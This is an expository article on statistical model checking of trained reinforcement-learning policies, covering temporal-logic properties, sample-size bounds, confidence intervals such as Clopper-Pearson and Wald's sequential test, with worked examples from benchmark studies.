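# Checking a trained policy against a temporal property from sampled runs: how many runs are needed and what they prove

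## What it means to check a policy by sampling its runs

Statistical model checking is a family of methods for estimating, from recorded runs of a system, the probability that the system obeys a precise rule about its behaviour over time. Engineers have used it on hardware, biological models and computer security, and in recent years on trained policies. A policy determines an agent's next action from what the agent has observed. A trained policy is often a neural network with a very large number of parameters, and an engineer can learn little about what the agent will do by reading them. It is easier to run the policy, say, a thousand times, record which runs obeyed the rule, and estimate how likely future runs are to obey it.

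*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) divides the procedure into three steps: sample a finite number of finite executions, check the property on each, and use statistics to infer something about the system. The inference may be an estimate, such as "the robot arrives in about 90% of runs", or a decision about whether the probability reaches a threshold. Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem use the threshold form, where the problem is to decide whether a random system S satisfies a property φ with probability at least θ.

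### From a policy to a Markov chain

Suppose a delivery robot in an office building starts near its charger and has to carry a parcel to a desk while keeping off the stairs. Its wheels sometimes slip and people walk in front of it, so the same action in the same place can have different results. The usual model of such an environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action.

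A decision process alone gives no probability to a whole run, because it leaves open which action comes next. A fixed policy fills the gap. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and T(s, a, s′) for the probability that this action leads to state s′. The probability of moving from s to s′ is then

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) · T(s, a, s′).

Fixing the policy removes the choice of action and leaves a Markov chain, a system whose next state is random and depends only on the present state. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) gives a small example with four positions. At position A, the policy chooses the action UP with probability 0.3, and UP leads to B with probability 0.2, so the chain moves from A to B with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

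Many policies have memory, which must be counted as part of the state so that the next state depends only on the present one. If the robot keeps a list of corridors it has found blocked, then a state is a position together with that list, and the next position and list depend only on the present ones. The internal state of a recurrent neural network can be included in the same way, though the resulting chain may be far too large to write down.

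A run is one recorded execution of the policy in its environment, from the start to a stopping point. In the chain, the probability of a finite run is the probability of its first state multiplied by the probabilities of all its steps. One can draw a run without knowing these probabilities by putting the environment in a fresh starting state and letting the policy act. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) explains that when the policy is a neural network, the simulation queries the network for an action at each step, and the network can otherwise remain a black box.

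Each run either satisfies the property or does not. If every run starts afresh, the results behave like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. That bias is the satisfaction probability p, the chance that a fresh run of the policy satisfies the property. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) uses the same model in robotics, treating a violation of the specification as a Bernoulli variable, a random quantity with only two possible values.

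The probability p is an average over everything random, including the starting state. A robot that fails in 5% of runs wherever it starts has p = 0.95. So does a robot that always fails when it starts in one corridor and never fails otherwise, if 5% of runs start in that corridor. Someone who works in that corridor would want a separate check of runs that start there.

### Rules about time

To check a rule on a thousand runs by computer, one has to write it without ambiguity. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for the verification of computer programs, is the standard language for this. It starts from plain facts that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is on the stairs", and links them over time with a few operators:

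- □A, "always A", is true of a run if A holds in every state.
- ◇B, "eventually B", is true if B holds in at least one state.
- A U B, "A until B", is true if B holds at some step and A holds at every step before it. Arrival at B is compulsory: a robot that avoids the stairs forever but never gets to the desk has not satisfied "avoid the stairs until the desk".

A number attached to an operator adds a time limit, so ◇≤200 B means "B within 200 steps". The sign ¬ means "not".

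Formulas in this logic describe infinite runs, but every recording is finite. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) studies a version of the logic that gives one of three answers for a finite recording. The answer is "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "undecided" otherwise. For the delivery robot, this gives the following results.

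| Rule | Formula | Answer from a finite run |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoid the stairs for 200 steps | □≤200 ¬stairs | False at the first step on the stairs; true after 200 steps without one |
| Reach the desk within 200 steps | ◇≤200 desk | True on arrival; false after 200 steps without arrival |
| Avoid the stairs until arrival at the desk | ¬stairs U desk | True on arrival, if the robot has kept off the stairs; false if the stairs come first; undecided while neither has happened |
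| Return to the charger infinitely often | □◇ charger | Undecided, however long the run |

The rules with a limit of 200 steps are time-bounded properties, so a run of known finite length always settles them. The other two are unbounded. A run may settle an until property early, late or never. The charger rule is a recurrence property, and no finite run can confirm or refute it by itself, because whatever the robot has done so far, it may still return to its charger infinitely often or never return again.

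Dropping the time limit from the simpler rules also changes what a run can show. Amjad and colleagues, following older usage, class "never enter the stairs" with no limit as a safety property, which a finite run can refute but not confirm. A finite run can confirm but not refute "eventually reach the desk", which is a guarantee property.

These answers come from the logic alone, which allows any state to follow any other. Knowledge of the building can settle more cases. For example, if the robot has rolled into a lift shaft with no way out, it can't reach the desk, even though the logic alone leaves that possibility open. Much of the work on unbounded properties involves extracting such knowledge, or a statistical substitute for it, from the runs themselves.

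Signal temporal logic extends these operators, with explicit time limits, to real-valued signals in continuous time, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. As *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains, it can also give each run a robustness score, which is positive when the run satisfies the rule by some margin and negative when the run violates it.

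### The number of runs and their length

The number of runs a check needs depends on how precise the answer should be and how much risk of error the tester will accept. It does not depend on the size of the system. Daca and colleagues compare this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on the size of the sample rather than the size of the population.

The length of each run depends on the property. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that for a bounded property, each run only needs as many steps as the time limit allows. The tester then needs no information about the system beyond the runs. For an unbounded property, the tester has to decide when to stop each run. Suppose that after 10,000 steps each, 700 of 1,000 runs have reached the desk safely, 100 have hit the stairs and 200 are still wandering.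 Statistical error aside, the long-run success rate could be anything from 70% to 90%, and even a million runs of the same length would not narrow that range.

### What a certificate states

Say the robot reaches the desk within 200 steps in 900 of 1,000 runs. The observed fraction, written p̂, is 0.90. The true p is probably somewhat different, since another thousand runs would have given 893 successes, or 911. A certificate deals with this by means of two numbers that the tester fixes in advance. The error margin ε is how far the estimate may lie from p. The error probability δ is the chance, over the draw of the sample, that the procedure gives a wrong answer. Together they promise that

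Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, we can certify for the robot that p lies between 0.85 and 0.95, using a procedure that is wrong at most 5% of the time.

The probability δ bounds how often the procedure produces an interval that misses p over many uses, though people often misread it as the chance that one particular interval is wrong. In the formula, p is fixed, while p̂ is random because it depends on which runs were sampled. Once the thousand runs are over, p̂ is fixed too. The interval from 0.85 to 0.95 then either contains p or it doesn't, and the tester can't use δ to find out which. If a hundred laboratories each carried out such a check with δ = 0.05, we would expect at most five of them, on average, to publish an interval that misses the true value, and those laboratories would see nothing odd in their own data.

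The certificate does not establish that there is a 95% probability that p lies in this interval, because that would require a prior distribution over p, which the procedure does not use. It also does not establish whether the next run will succeed. If p = 0.90, the robot fails one delivery in ten on average, whatever the certificate's confidence level.

δ limits the chance that the procedure issues a wrong certificate, so the chance of at least one error can grow each time a team uses the procedure. If a team certifies four rules with δ = 0.05 each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can be as high as 20%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the team can use δ = 0.0125 for each rule.

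The guarantee must also hold for every value of p, because p is unknown. Budde and colleagues call a method sound if it meets this condition. Several textbook formulas for confidence intervals are not sound, because they reach the stated confidence only on average over all values of p. For some values, they are wrong much more often than the stated confidence allows.

### Sampling compared with exhaustive checking

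Exhaustive probabilistic model checking calculates p numerically, without any δ, from every state and transition probability of the Markov chain. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safeguards for reinforcement learning, compares this approach with the statistical one on the same bounded property. The exact calculation takes a number of matrix multiplications proportional to the time limit, while the statistical version samples paths and gives an answer within a margin, with some probability of error. Both use transition probabilities estimated from data in that paper, so the exact answer is exact only for the estimated model.

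The exhaustive method needs a written model that is small enough to build. Gross and Spieker apply the model checker Storm to trained policies and can handle a neural network of any size, because they only query it for its action probabilities. Their method requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. In one of their tests, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. The resulting Markov chain has 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and Storm computes a probability of 0.84 that the agent collides within 100 steps. The check took 1,325 seconds, nearly all of it spent building the model. The state count equals 25³, which fits three objects with 25 possible positions each. If so, one more obstacle would raise the count to 390,625, and a fifth object would raise it to almost ten million. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and it was a main reason researchers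 invented the statistical approach.

Sampling lets us check a policy without a formal model of its environment. *PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, presents a tool that checks trained agents in any environment with the Gymnasium interface, a common standard in reinforcement learning. The environment has to supply a function that resets it and another that carries out a step. Earlier tools for the same purpose needed a formal model written in a special language, and most benchmarks in the field don't have one. Without the model, the answer has an error margin ε and a probability δ of being off by more than that, and unbounded properties become hard to check.

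### What every guarantee assumes

The statistics rest on three assumptions, and the runs themselves may give no warning when one of them fails.

**The runs must be independent**, so the outcome of one must not affect the next. This condition fails if a robot starts each run where the last one ended, with whatever charge is left in its battery. It also fails if a simulator restarts with the same random seed, because it then produces copies of one run. A thousand runs spread over ten floor plans are less obviously a problem, but for a question about floor plans in general, that sample is closer to ten draws than to a thousand.

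The policy must be the same in every run and the same one that goes into use, including how it makes random choices. In a climbing game, Gross and Spieker compared a policy that picks its actions at random with a simplified version that always takes the most probable action. The simplified version had a collision probability of 0.0, and the actual policy had 1.0. Scores collected during training don't meet this requirement, because the policy changes from one run to the next and tries out actions in order to learn. When Gros and colleagues added separate evaluation runs throughout training, the training scores mostly fell outside the confidence intervals from those runs. A team that tests twenty policies and keeps the one with the best score also needs fresh runs to certify it, because the winning score is partly luck.

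The starting states, the floor, the people in the corridor and everything else that is random must have the same distribution in the tests as in use, because the satisfaction probability p is defined only relative to these conditions. If the tests take place at night and the deliveries by day, the tests estimate p for nights, and more night runs only make that estimate more precise.

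## Simulated agents with a step limit: estimating the probability of success

Racetrack is a benchmark game in which a car crosses a grid map to a goal line, and each attempt to speed up or slow down may fail at random. In *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020) used sampling to check a neural network trained to play it. They treated the network as a black box that chose every action in a formal model of the game. With those choices fixed, the model is a Markov chain, so they could analyze the network's driving with the statistical model checker in the Modest Toolset, an existing collection of verification programs. For comparison, they computed the best possible policy by exhaustive model checking of the same game.

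PyDSMC, which Gros and colleagues published in 2025, applies this approach to environments that have no formal model. The Python package index, PyPI, lists a release from March 2026.

### Eight agents and what they did

PyDSMC was tested on eight agents, each trained on a different standard task. Four of the tasks involve robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A user defines a property by writing a short function that reads a recorded run and returns a number. For collisions in Minigrid, the function returns 1 if the last reward in the run was −1, and 0 otherwise. The same batch of runs is used to evaluate all the properties of a task.

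| Task | What the agent has to do | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Reach a goal cell past three moving obstacles | Goal reached in 49% of runs, collisions in 0%, average run 112 steps |
| MountainCar | Drive a weak car out of a valley | Goal reached in 100% of runs, average run 81 steps |
| ProcGrid Traffic Gym | Drive along a randomly generated racetrack | Goal reached in 84% of runs, crash into a wall in 8% |
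| Breakout | Clear blocks with a ball and paddle | First life lost after 259 steps on average |
| Ant | Move a four-legged robot forward | Average run 780 steps, standard deviation 326 |
| Half Cheetah | Run as fast as possible | Negative total reward in 0.9% of runs |
| Humanoid | Walk forward without falling | Average run 937 steps |
| Humanoid Standup | Get up from the floor | Average total reward 146,414 |

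Gros and colleagues set the error probability at 0.05 for every estimate. The error margin was 0.025 for the probability of reaching the goal and 2.5% of the estimated value for the other standard properties. PyDSMC sampled until every interval for a task was narrow enough, except in Breakout, where it stopped after 10,000 games. The full results table has 33 intervals, and we would expect one or two of them to miss the true value even if every method had the stated error probability.

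The Minigrid agent starts in a random cell and has 144 steps to reach the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × steps/144, hitting an obstacle earns −1, and anything else earns nothing. We can infer little about the agent's behaviour from its average total reward of 0.25. An agent that reached the goal in 20 steps in 60% of runs and hit an obstacle in another 28% would score about the same.

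The separate properties rule that out. The agent reached the goal in 49% of runs and never collided, so the other 51% must have lasted the full 144 steps. For the average over all runs to be 112 steps, the successful runs must have taken about 79. A run of that length earns about 0.51, and 49% of 0.51 is 0.25, so the figures are consistent. Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent often stands still until time runs out, but the figures establish only that it ran out of time without hitting anything. An agent that circled in an empty corner would produce the same four numbers. Another property, such as the number of different cells visited, would be needed to distinguish the two behaviors.

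### What the step limit does to the property

The Minigrid agent must reach the goal within 144 steps without a collision on the way. In temporal logic, this property is ¬collision U≤144 goal. A run that is still going at step 144 counts as a failure.

The 51% of runs that timed out would be undecided without the limit. Statistical error aside, the measured success and collision rates are therefore only lower bounds on the rates without a limit. This makes the success estimate conservative but the collision estimate optimistic, since an agent that waits until the step limit has no recorded collisions.

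Gymnasium has separate signals for runs that end because the task is over and runs cut off by the time limit, so a property can treat the two differently. Changing the limit may change the policy's behaviour. The Ant agent's observation includes the time, so the same network would receive different inputs under a different limit.

Breakout has no step limit. The agent lost the first of its five lives after 259 steps on average. At that rate, a game would last about 1,300 steps, but the average game lasted 26,484. The average score was only 26 out of a possible 864, which suggests that the games were prolonged by long waits rather than long rallies. Gros and colleagues do not comment on the extra length.

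### Deriving the number of runs

In 1959, Masashi Okamoto proved a bound that gives a number of runs k sufficient to estimate a success probability p to within ε, with error probability at most δ. Many authors call it the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published a few years later. Budde and colleagues start from Okamoto's inequality. Its proof is short enough to give here.

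Let Xᵢ be 1 if run i satisfies the property and 0 if it does not, so that the observed fraction p̂ is the average of X₁ to X_k. We first bound the chance that p̂ is too high by ε or more. For any positive number t, the event p̂ − p ≥ ε is the same as the event exp(tk(p̂ − p)) ≥ exp(tkε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Therefore

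Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−tkε) · E[exp(tk(p̂ − p))].

The exponent tk(p̂ − p) is the sum of the k terms t(Xᵢ − p). Because the runs are independent, the mean of the product of their exponentials is the product of the means, and because every run has the same p, those means are equal:

E[exp(tk(p̂ − p))] = (E[exp(t(X − p))])ᵏ.

Next we need a limit on E[exp(t(X − p))]. Its logarithm, as a function of t, is 0 at t = 0 and has slope 0 there. Its second derivative is always the variance of some variable that takes only the values 0 and 1, and such a variance is never more than 1/4. Integrating twice shows that the logarithm is at most t²/8, so

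Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−tkε + kt²/8).

This holds for every positive t, so we may choose the t that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is t = 4ε, which gives exp(−2kε²). The same argument bounds the chance that p̂ is too low by ε or more. The chance of an error in either direction is then at most 2·exp(−2kε²), and we want this to be no more than δ. Taking logarithms and solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

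For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough.

In this formula, the number of runs depends more strongly on the error margin than on the error probability. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs. With the margin unchanged, reducing the error probability from one in twenty to one in a thousand only about doubles the number, to 38,005, and reducing it to one in a million raises the number to 72,544.

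### Why the size of the system drops out

The number of runs given by the formula depends only on ε and δ. The proof uses three facts about the runs: each result is 0 or 1, the results are independent, and each has the same probability p of being 1. The number of states in the environment and the number of parameters in the network don't matter, because each run contributes one bit to the estimate, and the variance of that bit is at most 1/4 however complicated the system is. A grid with a few dozen cells and a simulated humanoid with continuous joint angles therefore need the same 18,445 runs.

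Size and complexity affect how long each run takes. The widths of the Minigrid intervals imply about 249,000 runs in total, or 28 million steps, which took 45 minutes. The 10,000 Breakout games took 265 million steps and more than ten and a half hours. A larger network would also make each step slower, without increasing the number of runs.

### Why the textbook interval is not sound

Most introductory courses teach a different formula, the normal or Wald interval:

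p̂ ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It rests on two approximations. The first is that p̂ follows a bell curve around p, which is roughly true when k is large and p is not too near 0 or 1. The other is that p̂ can stand in for the unknown p when we calculate the spread of that curve.

Both approximations are unreliable for rare events, as the Minigrid collisions show. PyDSMC used the normal interval here, and it met the target width at 1,000 runs. With no collisions, p̂ is 0, so the expression under the square root is 0 and the interval is [0, 0]. Taken literally, this means that the agent never collides. The estimate looks exact because the formula calculates the spread from the sample, and the outcomes don't vary in a sample without collisions.

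If an agent collides with probability 0.001 per run, the chance that 1,000 runs contain no collision is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In all those cases the interval is [0, 0], which misses the true value. Nearly all other samples give an interval that contains it, so the formula's actual coverage is about 63% instead of the nominal 95%.

The coverage probability is the chance, for a given k and p, that the interval contains p. Budde and colleagues explain how to calculate it exactly. With 50 runs there are only 51 possible numbers of successes, so one can compute the interval for each and add up the probabilities of those whose interval contains p. A sound method has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every p. For 50 runs and a stated confidence of 90%, the normal interval has coverage below 90% at many values of p, while the Okamoto bound has coverage above 98% at every p. Such a large surplus is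 wasteful, because fewer runs would have been enough to guarantee 90%.

### Clopper-Pearson and Wilson

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a bell curve. The binomial distribution gives the exact probability of each possible number of successes. Suppose we observe s successes in k runs. The upper limit is the value of p at which the probability of s or fewer successes is δ/2. The lower limit is the value at which the probability of s or more successes is δ/2. When s is 0, the lower limit is 0, and when s equals k, the upper limit is 1.

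The interval misses the true p with probability at most δ, for every p. If p lies above the upper limit, then s is so low that the probability of s or fewer successes under p is below δ/2. All counts this low together have a probability of at most δ/2. By the same argument, the lower limit exceeds p with probability at most δ/2.

If the agent has no collisions in 1,000 runs, the upper limit u on its collision probability solves (1 − u)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives u = 0.0037. The certificate is therefore a collision rate of at most 0.37%. If none of the roughly 249,000 Minigrid runs contained a collision, the limit falls to about 0.0015%.

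The choice of formula still matters when some runs fail. The Half Cheetah agent's 0.9% failure rate corresponds to 18 failures in 2,000 runs. Gros and colleagues report a normal interval of 0.49% to 1.31%, whereas Clopper-Pearson gives about 0.53% to 1.42%. The normal interval therefore understates the worst plausible failure rate.

The Wilson interval still uses the bell curve, but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It contains every p that lies within z of these standard errors of the observed p̂. The interval therefore does not shrink to a single point at p̂ = 0, but its coverage still reaches the stated level only on average. A continuity correction widens the interval slightly to account for approximating a whole number of successes with a smooth curve.

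*What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) states that the corrected Wilson interval always has sufficient coverage, and an early version of the paper by Budde and colleagues recommended it alongside Clopper-Pearson. The revised version lists it as unsound because its coverage is too low at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. Budde and colleagues' model checker, modes, used the corrected Wilson interval by default in version 3.1.273 and had switched to Clopper-Pearson by version 3.1.281.

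To plan a check in advance, a tester needs a number of runs, k, that is enough whatever the result. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the Clopper-Pearson and corrected Wilson intervals are widest when exactly half the runs succeed, subject to a minor condition on k for Wilson. The tester can therefore assume p̂ = 1/2 and find the smallest k that makes the interval narrow enough. The table compares the methods at 95% confidence.

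| Method | Runs needed for ε = 0.01 | Interval after 1,000 runs without a collision | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,604 | 0 to 0 | No |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 9,700 | 0 to 0.48% | No, by a small shortfall |
| Clopper-Pearson | 9,701 | 0 to 0.37% | Yes |
| Okamoto | 18,445 | 0 to 4.3% | Yes |

Clopper-Pearson needs 97 more runs than the normal interval in the worst case, an increase of about 1%. The Okamoto bound needs nearly twice as many runs as Clopper-Pearson, and when no failures are observed, its upper limit on the failure probability is more than ten times higher. The Okamoto bound is still useful for rough planning because it can be worked out on a pocket calculator. The difference in runs also shrinks as the required confidence rises. Clopper-Pearson needs 47% fewer runs than Okamoto at δ = 0.05, but a little under 30% fewer at δ = 0.001.

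### Average rewards

Many reinforcement learning tasks have no clear success or failure, and the quantity of interest is an average total reward. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case if the total reward of a run always lies between two known limits a and b. The number of runs is then

k ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of runs needed grows with the square of the reward's range, so a loose limit on the reward means many more runs. If no limit is known, no method can be sound, because a reward too rare to appear in the sample could still be large enough to dominate the average. Budde and colleagues demonstrate this with a system that gives a reward of 1,000 once in a thousand runs on average and otherwise nothing. With samples of 500 runs, the normal interval at 95% confidence contained the true average only 39% of the time, which is about how often 500 runs include a reward.

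For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of rewards at once. The lower end of the interval comes from counting a small fraction of the runs, those with the highest rewards, as if they had earned the minimum. The upper end comes from counting a small fraction with the lowest rewards as if they had earned the maximum. This interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

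In Breakout the fraction is 1.4%. The average score was 25.8, and the interval runs from 24.8 to 37.5. The interval extends further above the average than below it because the agent's scores are close to the minimum of 0 and far from the maximum of 864, so moving a few runs to the maximum changes the average much more than moving them to the minimum.

PyDSMC's results on two other tasks show how strongly the number of runs needed depends on the limits assumed for the reward. In MountainCar, the total reward hardly varied, with an average of 95 and a standard deviation of 0.49, yet the sound method needed 31,000 runs to reach the target width. Gros and colleagues state a minimum reward of −999. But the penalty is at most 0.1 per step for at most 999 steps, so the real minimum is about −100, and they used a range more than five times too wide.

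For ProcGrid Traffic Gym, the paper states a maximum reward of 150 but reports an average of 208.8, which is impossible. The reward rules allow up to 250. Either the paper misprints the maximum or the calculation used the wrong one. If the calculation used the wrong one, the guarantee for that average does not hold, even if the method is sound.

### Which methods the tools use

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers, eight of which can estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs. Of these eight, Prism, Sbip and Fig default to an unsound method. Three others default to the Okamoto bound, which is sound but requires more runs than necessary. Only Cosmos and Uppaal SMC default to Clopper-Pearson.

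Tools do worse when the user specifies the error margin and the tool has to find the number of runs. Of ten tools that do this, only Plasma Lab and Sbip use a provably sound method, the Okamoto bound. Most of the others recompute an interval as the runs come in and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with Clopper-Pearson intervals, because the width depends on p̂ and the procedure tends to stop when p̂ happens to be extreme. Some other methods of stopping early are sound.

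To see how much this matters in practice, Budde and colleagues measured coverage on 44 benchmark problems, all of which concern average rewards rather than probabilities. For each problem and method, they computed 5,000 intervals at 95% confidence and counted how many contained the reference value. The fixed-size methods used 1,000 runs per interval.

| Method | Problems with coverage clearly below 95% | Lowest coverage | Average coverage |
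|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval, fixed number of runs | 10 of 44 | 90.8% | 94.6% |
| Student's t interval, fixed number of runs | 9 of 44 | 90.2% | 94.7% |
| Normal interval, stop when narrow enough | 16 of 44 | 72.3% | 93.7% |
| Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz, fixed number of runs | 0 of 44 | 99.9% | 100% |

With a fixed number of runs, the textbook formulas usually did little harm. On the worst problem, the normal interval was wrong about 9% of the time instead of 5%, which many users could accept. Stopping when the interval looked narrow enough was much riskier, with an error rate of almost 28% on one problem. The sound methods were too conservative, with coverage close to 100% when 95% would have been enough. Hoeffding's inequality with a given error margin needed so many runs that 39 of the 44 problems hit a ten-minute time limit.

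PyDSMC includes both sound and unsound methods and uses the unsound ones by default. Gros and colleagues report that Clopper-Pearson needs about twice as many runs as the normal interval at their default settings. Much of that difference is probably because the number of runs for Clopper-Pearson is planned for p = 1/2, while sampling with the normal interval can stop earlier if the success rate is high or low.

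In their own experiments, they used normal intervals to estimate all the goal-reaching and collision rates. Clopper-Pearson intervals, which are sound, need about 1,580 runs for an error margin of 0.025. The reward estimates already required at least 23,000 runs on each of the three tasks with a goal, so Clopper-Pearson intervals for the success rates would have needed no extra runs.

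## Neural-network controllers tested against a threshold: stopping when the evidence suffices

An engineer who has to approve a controller may only need to know whether p is above a threshold. If a walking robot must complete its course in more than 95% of runs, for example, the engineer has to find out whether p is above 0.95, which can take far fewer runs than estimating p precisely. If the robot in fact succeeds 99% of the time, the runs only have to rule out values of about 0.95 and below, not distinguish 0.98 from 0.995. When a robot is very good or very bad, the evidence also becomes sufficient early, so the tester can save runs by using a method designed to stop at that point.

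### Three controllers and their thresholds

Zarei, Wang and Pajic tested three simulated systems with neural-network controllers against thresholds in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), an early paper from the same year as the Racetrack study. They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic and randomly drew the starting conditions or, in one case, the input signal.

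- A car has to climb out of a valley within 4, 7 or 10 seconds. Its network has two layers, with 25 and 15 neurons.
- A two-legged robot has to walk past a mark within five seconds without falling, tilting by more than 45 degrees or drifting too far sideways. As a formula, this is ◇≤5 (x > 2.4) ∧ □≤5 (¬fallen ∧ ¬tilted ∧ ¬off course), where ∧ means "and". The network has two layers of 400 neurons, which put it beyond the reach of exhaustive tools at the time.
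- A magnet has to hover at a height that changes at random. The position error, added up over five seconds, has to stay below a limit.

The test draws a small batch of runs and calculates a Clopper-Pearson significance level. This is the probability of a result at least as far from the threshold, on the same side, if p were exactly at the threshold. If the level is above a chosen α, the test draws another batch. Otherwise it stops and reports which side of the threshold the observed fraction is on. Zarei and colleagues carried out each test 100 times and took the majority verdict. The table gives their results for α = 0.01.

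| Requirement | Verdicts | Average runs per test |
|---|---|---|
| Car at the top within 4 s | p below 0.3 | 34 |
| Car at the top within 7 s | p above 0.3 and below 0.6 | 120 and 35 |
| Car at the top within 10 s | p above 0.6 and below 0.9 | 24 and 160 |
| Robot safely past 2.4 | p above 0.88 and below 0.98 | 42 and 74 |
| Robot safely past 3.0 | p above 0.80 and below 0.88 | 160 and 140 |
| Magnet error below 1.00 | p below 0.5 | 16 |
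| Magnet error below 1.05 | p below 0.5 | 36 |
| Magnet error below 1.10 | p above 0.5 and below 0.7 | 330 and 56 |

Across all settings, the average number of runs ranged from 2.2 to 330. The lowest figure comes from testing the car with the 4-second limit against a threshold of 0.9 at α = 0.05. Two failures in a row are enough to end that test, because they would have a probability of only 0.1² = 0.01 if p were 0.9. The tests took the most runs when p was close to the threshold.

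For the car and the magnet, the published answer "True" has to mean that p is below the threshold, since otherwise the car's success rate would be above 0.6 but not above 0.3. Zarei and colleagues write that the car's success rate reaches 0.9 at a time limit between 7 and 10 seconds, but on this reading it is still below 0.9 at 10 seconds. The robot's figures are less reliable. The reported average for one test against a threshold of 0.8 at α = 0.05 is 6.7 runs, but even an unbroken series of successes would take 14 runs to reach the verdict that p is above 0.8.

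The study did not show that any controller satisfies its requirement with a probability above 0.9. It is therefore better evidence that sampling can handle large networks than that these controllers were reliable.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the standard method for stopping early in the 1940s. Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues (2014), in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, describe how Younes adapted it to statistical model checking. The tester chooses a threshold θ and a half-width w, and the test compares two hypotheses:

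- H₊: p ≥ θ + w
- H₋: p ≤ θ − w

The values between θ − w and θ + w form the indifference region, where the tester accepts either answer. The tester also chooses α, the largest acceptable chance of a "yes" when H₋ is true, and β, the largest acceptable chance of a "no" when H₊ is true.

After s successes and f failures, the test calculates how much more probable these results are with p = θ + w than with p = θ − w. The logarithm of that ratio is

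Λ = s · ln[(θ + w)/(θ − w)] + f · ln[(1 − θ − w)/(1 − θ + w)].

Each success raises Λ and each failure lowers it. The test stops with "yes" when Λ ≥ ln[(1 − β)/α] and with "no" when Λ ≤ ln[β/(1 − α)]. Otherwise, it draws another run.

Let θ = 0.95, w = 0.01 and α = β = 0.01. A success then adds ln(0.96/0.94) = 0.0211, a failure subtracts ln(0.06/0.04) = 0.4055, and the limits are ±ln 99 = ±4.595. If every run succeeds, the test ends with "yes" after 219 runs. If the first twelve runs all fail, it ends with "no". Each failure cancels about 19 successes.

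The limits control the errors because every sequence of results that ends in "yes" is at least 99 times as probable with p = 0.96 as with p = 0.94. The total probability of these sequences at p = 0.96 can't exceed 1, so their total probability at p = 0.94, which is the chance of a false "yes", is at most 1/99, or 1.01%. This is above 1% because Wald's limits are slightly approximate, and limits of ±ln 100 would remove the excess. The same argument applies to a false "no".

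Each run changes Λ by 0.0211p − 0.4055(1 − p) on average. The average number of runs is the average final value of Λ divided by this change, if we ignore the small amount by which Λ overshoots a limit.

| True p | Average change in Λ per run | Chance of "yes" | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +0.0168 | Almost 100% | 270 |
| 0.96 | +0.0040 | 99% | 1,130 |
| 0.95 | −0.0003 | 43% | 2,400 |
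| 0.945 | −0.0024 | 8% | 1,600 |
| 0.94 | −0.0045 | 1% | 990 |

With a fixed number of runs, the tester would answer "yes" if at least 95% of them succeeded. Hoeffding's inequality then requires ln(100)/(2 × 0.01²) = 23,026 runs to keep both errors to 1%. Most of the difference between 23,026 and the 1,130 runs with early stopping arises because Hoeffding's formula allows for the largest possible variance, which is about five times the variance near p = 0.95. A fixed-size formula from Reijsbergen and colleagues, which uses the actual variance and a bell-curve approximation, gives about 3,050 runs. Compared with that figure, stopping early reduces the number of runs by a factor of about three when p is at the edge of the indifference region, and by a factor of eleven when p = 0.99.

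Reijsbergen and colleagues simulated a similar comparison with a threshold of 0.5, a true p of 0.6 and both error rates set to 5%. With w = 0.1, Wald's test took 37 runs on average and the fixed-size version took 64. With w = 0.01, the figures were 371 and 6,760. If p is far from the threshold and the indifference region is narrow, a test that can stop early needs many fewer runs than a fixed-size test.

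A "yes" in the example certifies p > 0.94 rather than p > 0.95. A controller with p = 0.945 would pass about 8% of the time. If 0.95 is a strict requirement, the tester can move the indifference region above it and compare p ≤ 0.95 with p ≥ 0.97. The test then still needs only about 300 runs on average if p = 0.99.

### Why p at the threshold defeats the test

Without an indifference region, the test would have to give the right answer, with an error probability of at most 1%, whenever p is above or below 0.95. Any such test almost always runs forever when p is exactly 0.95.

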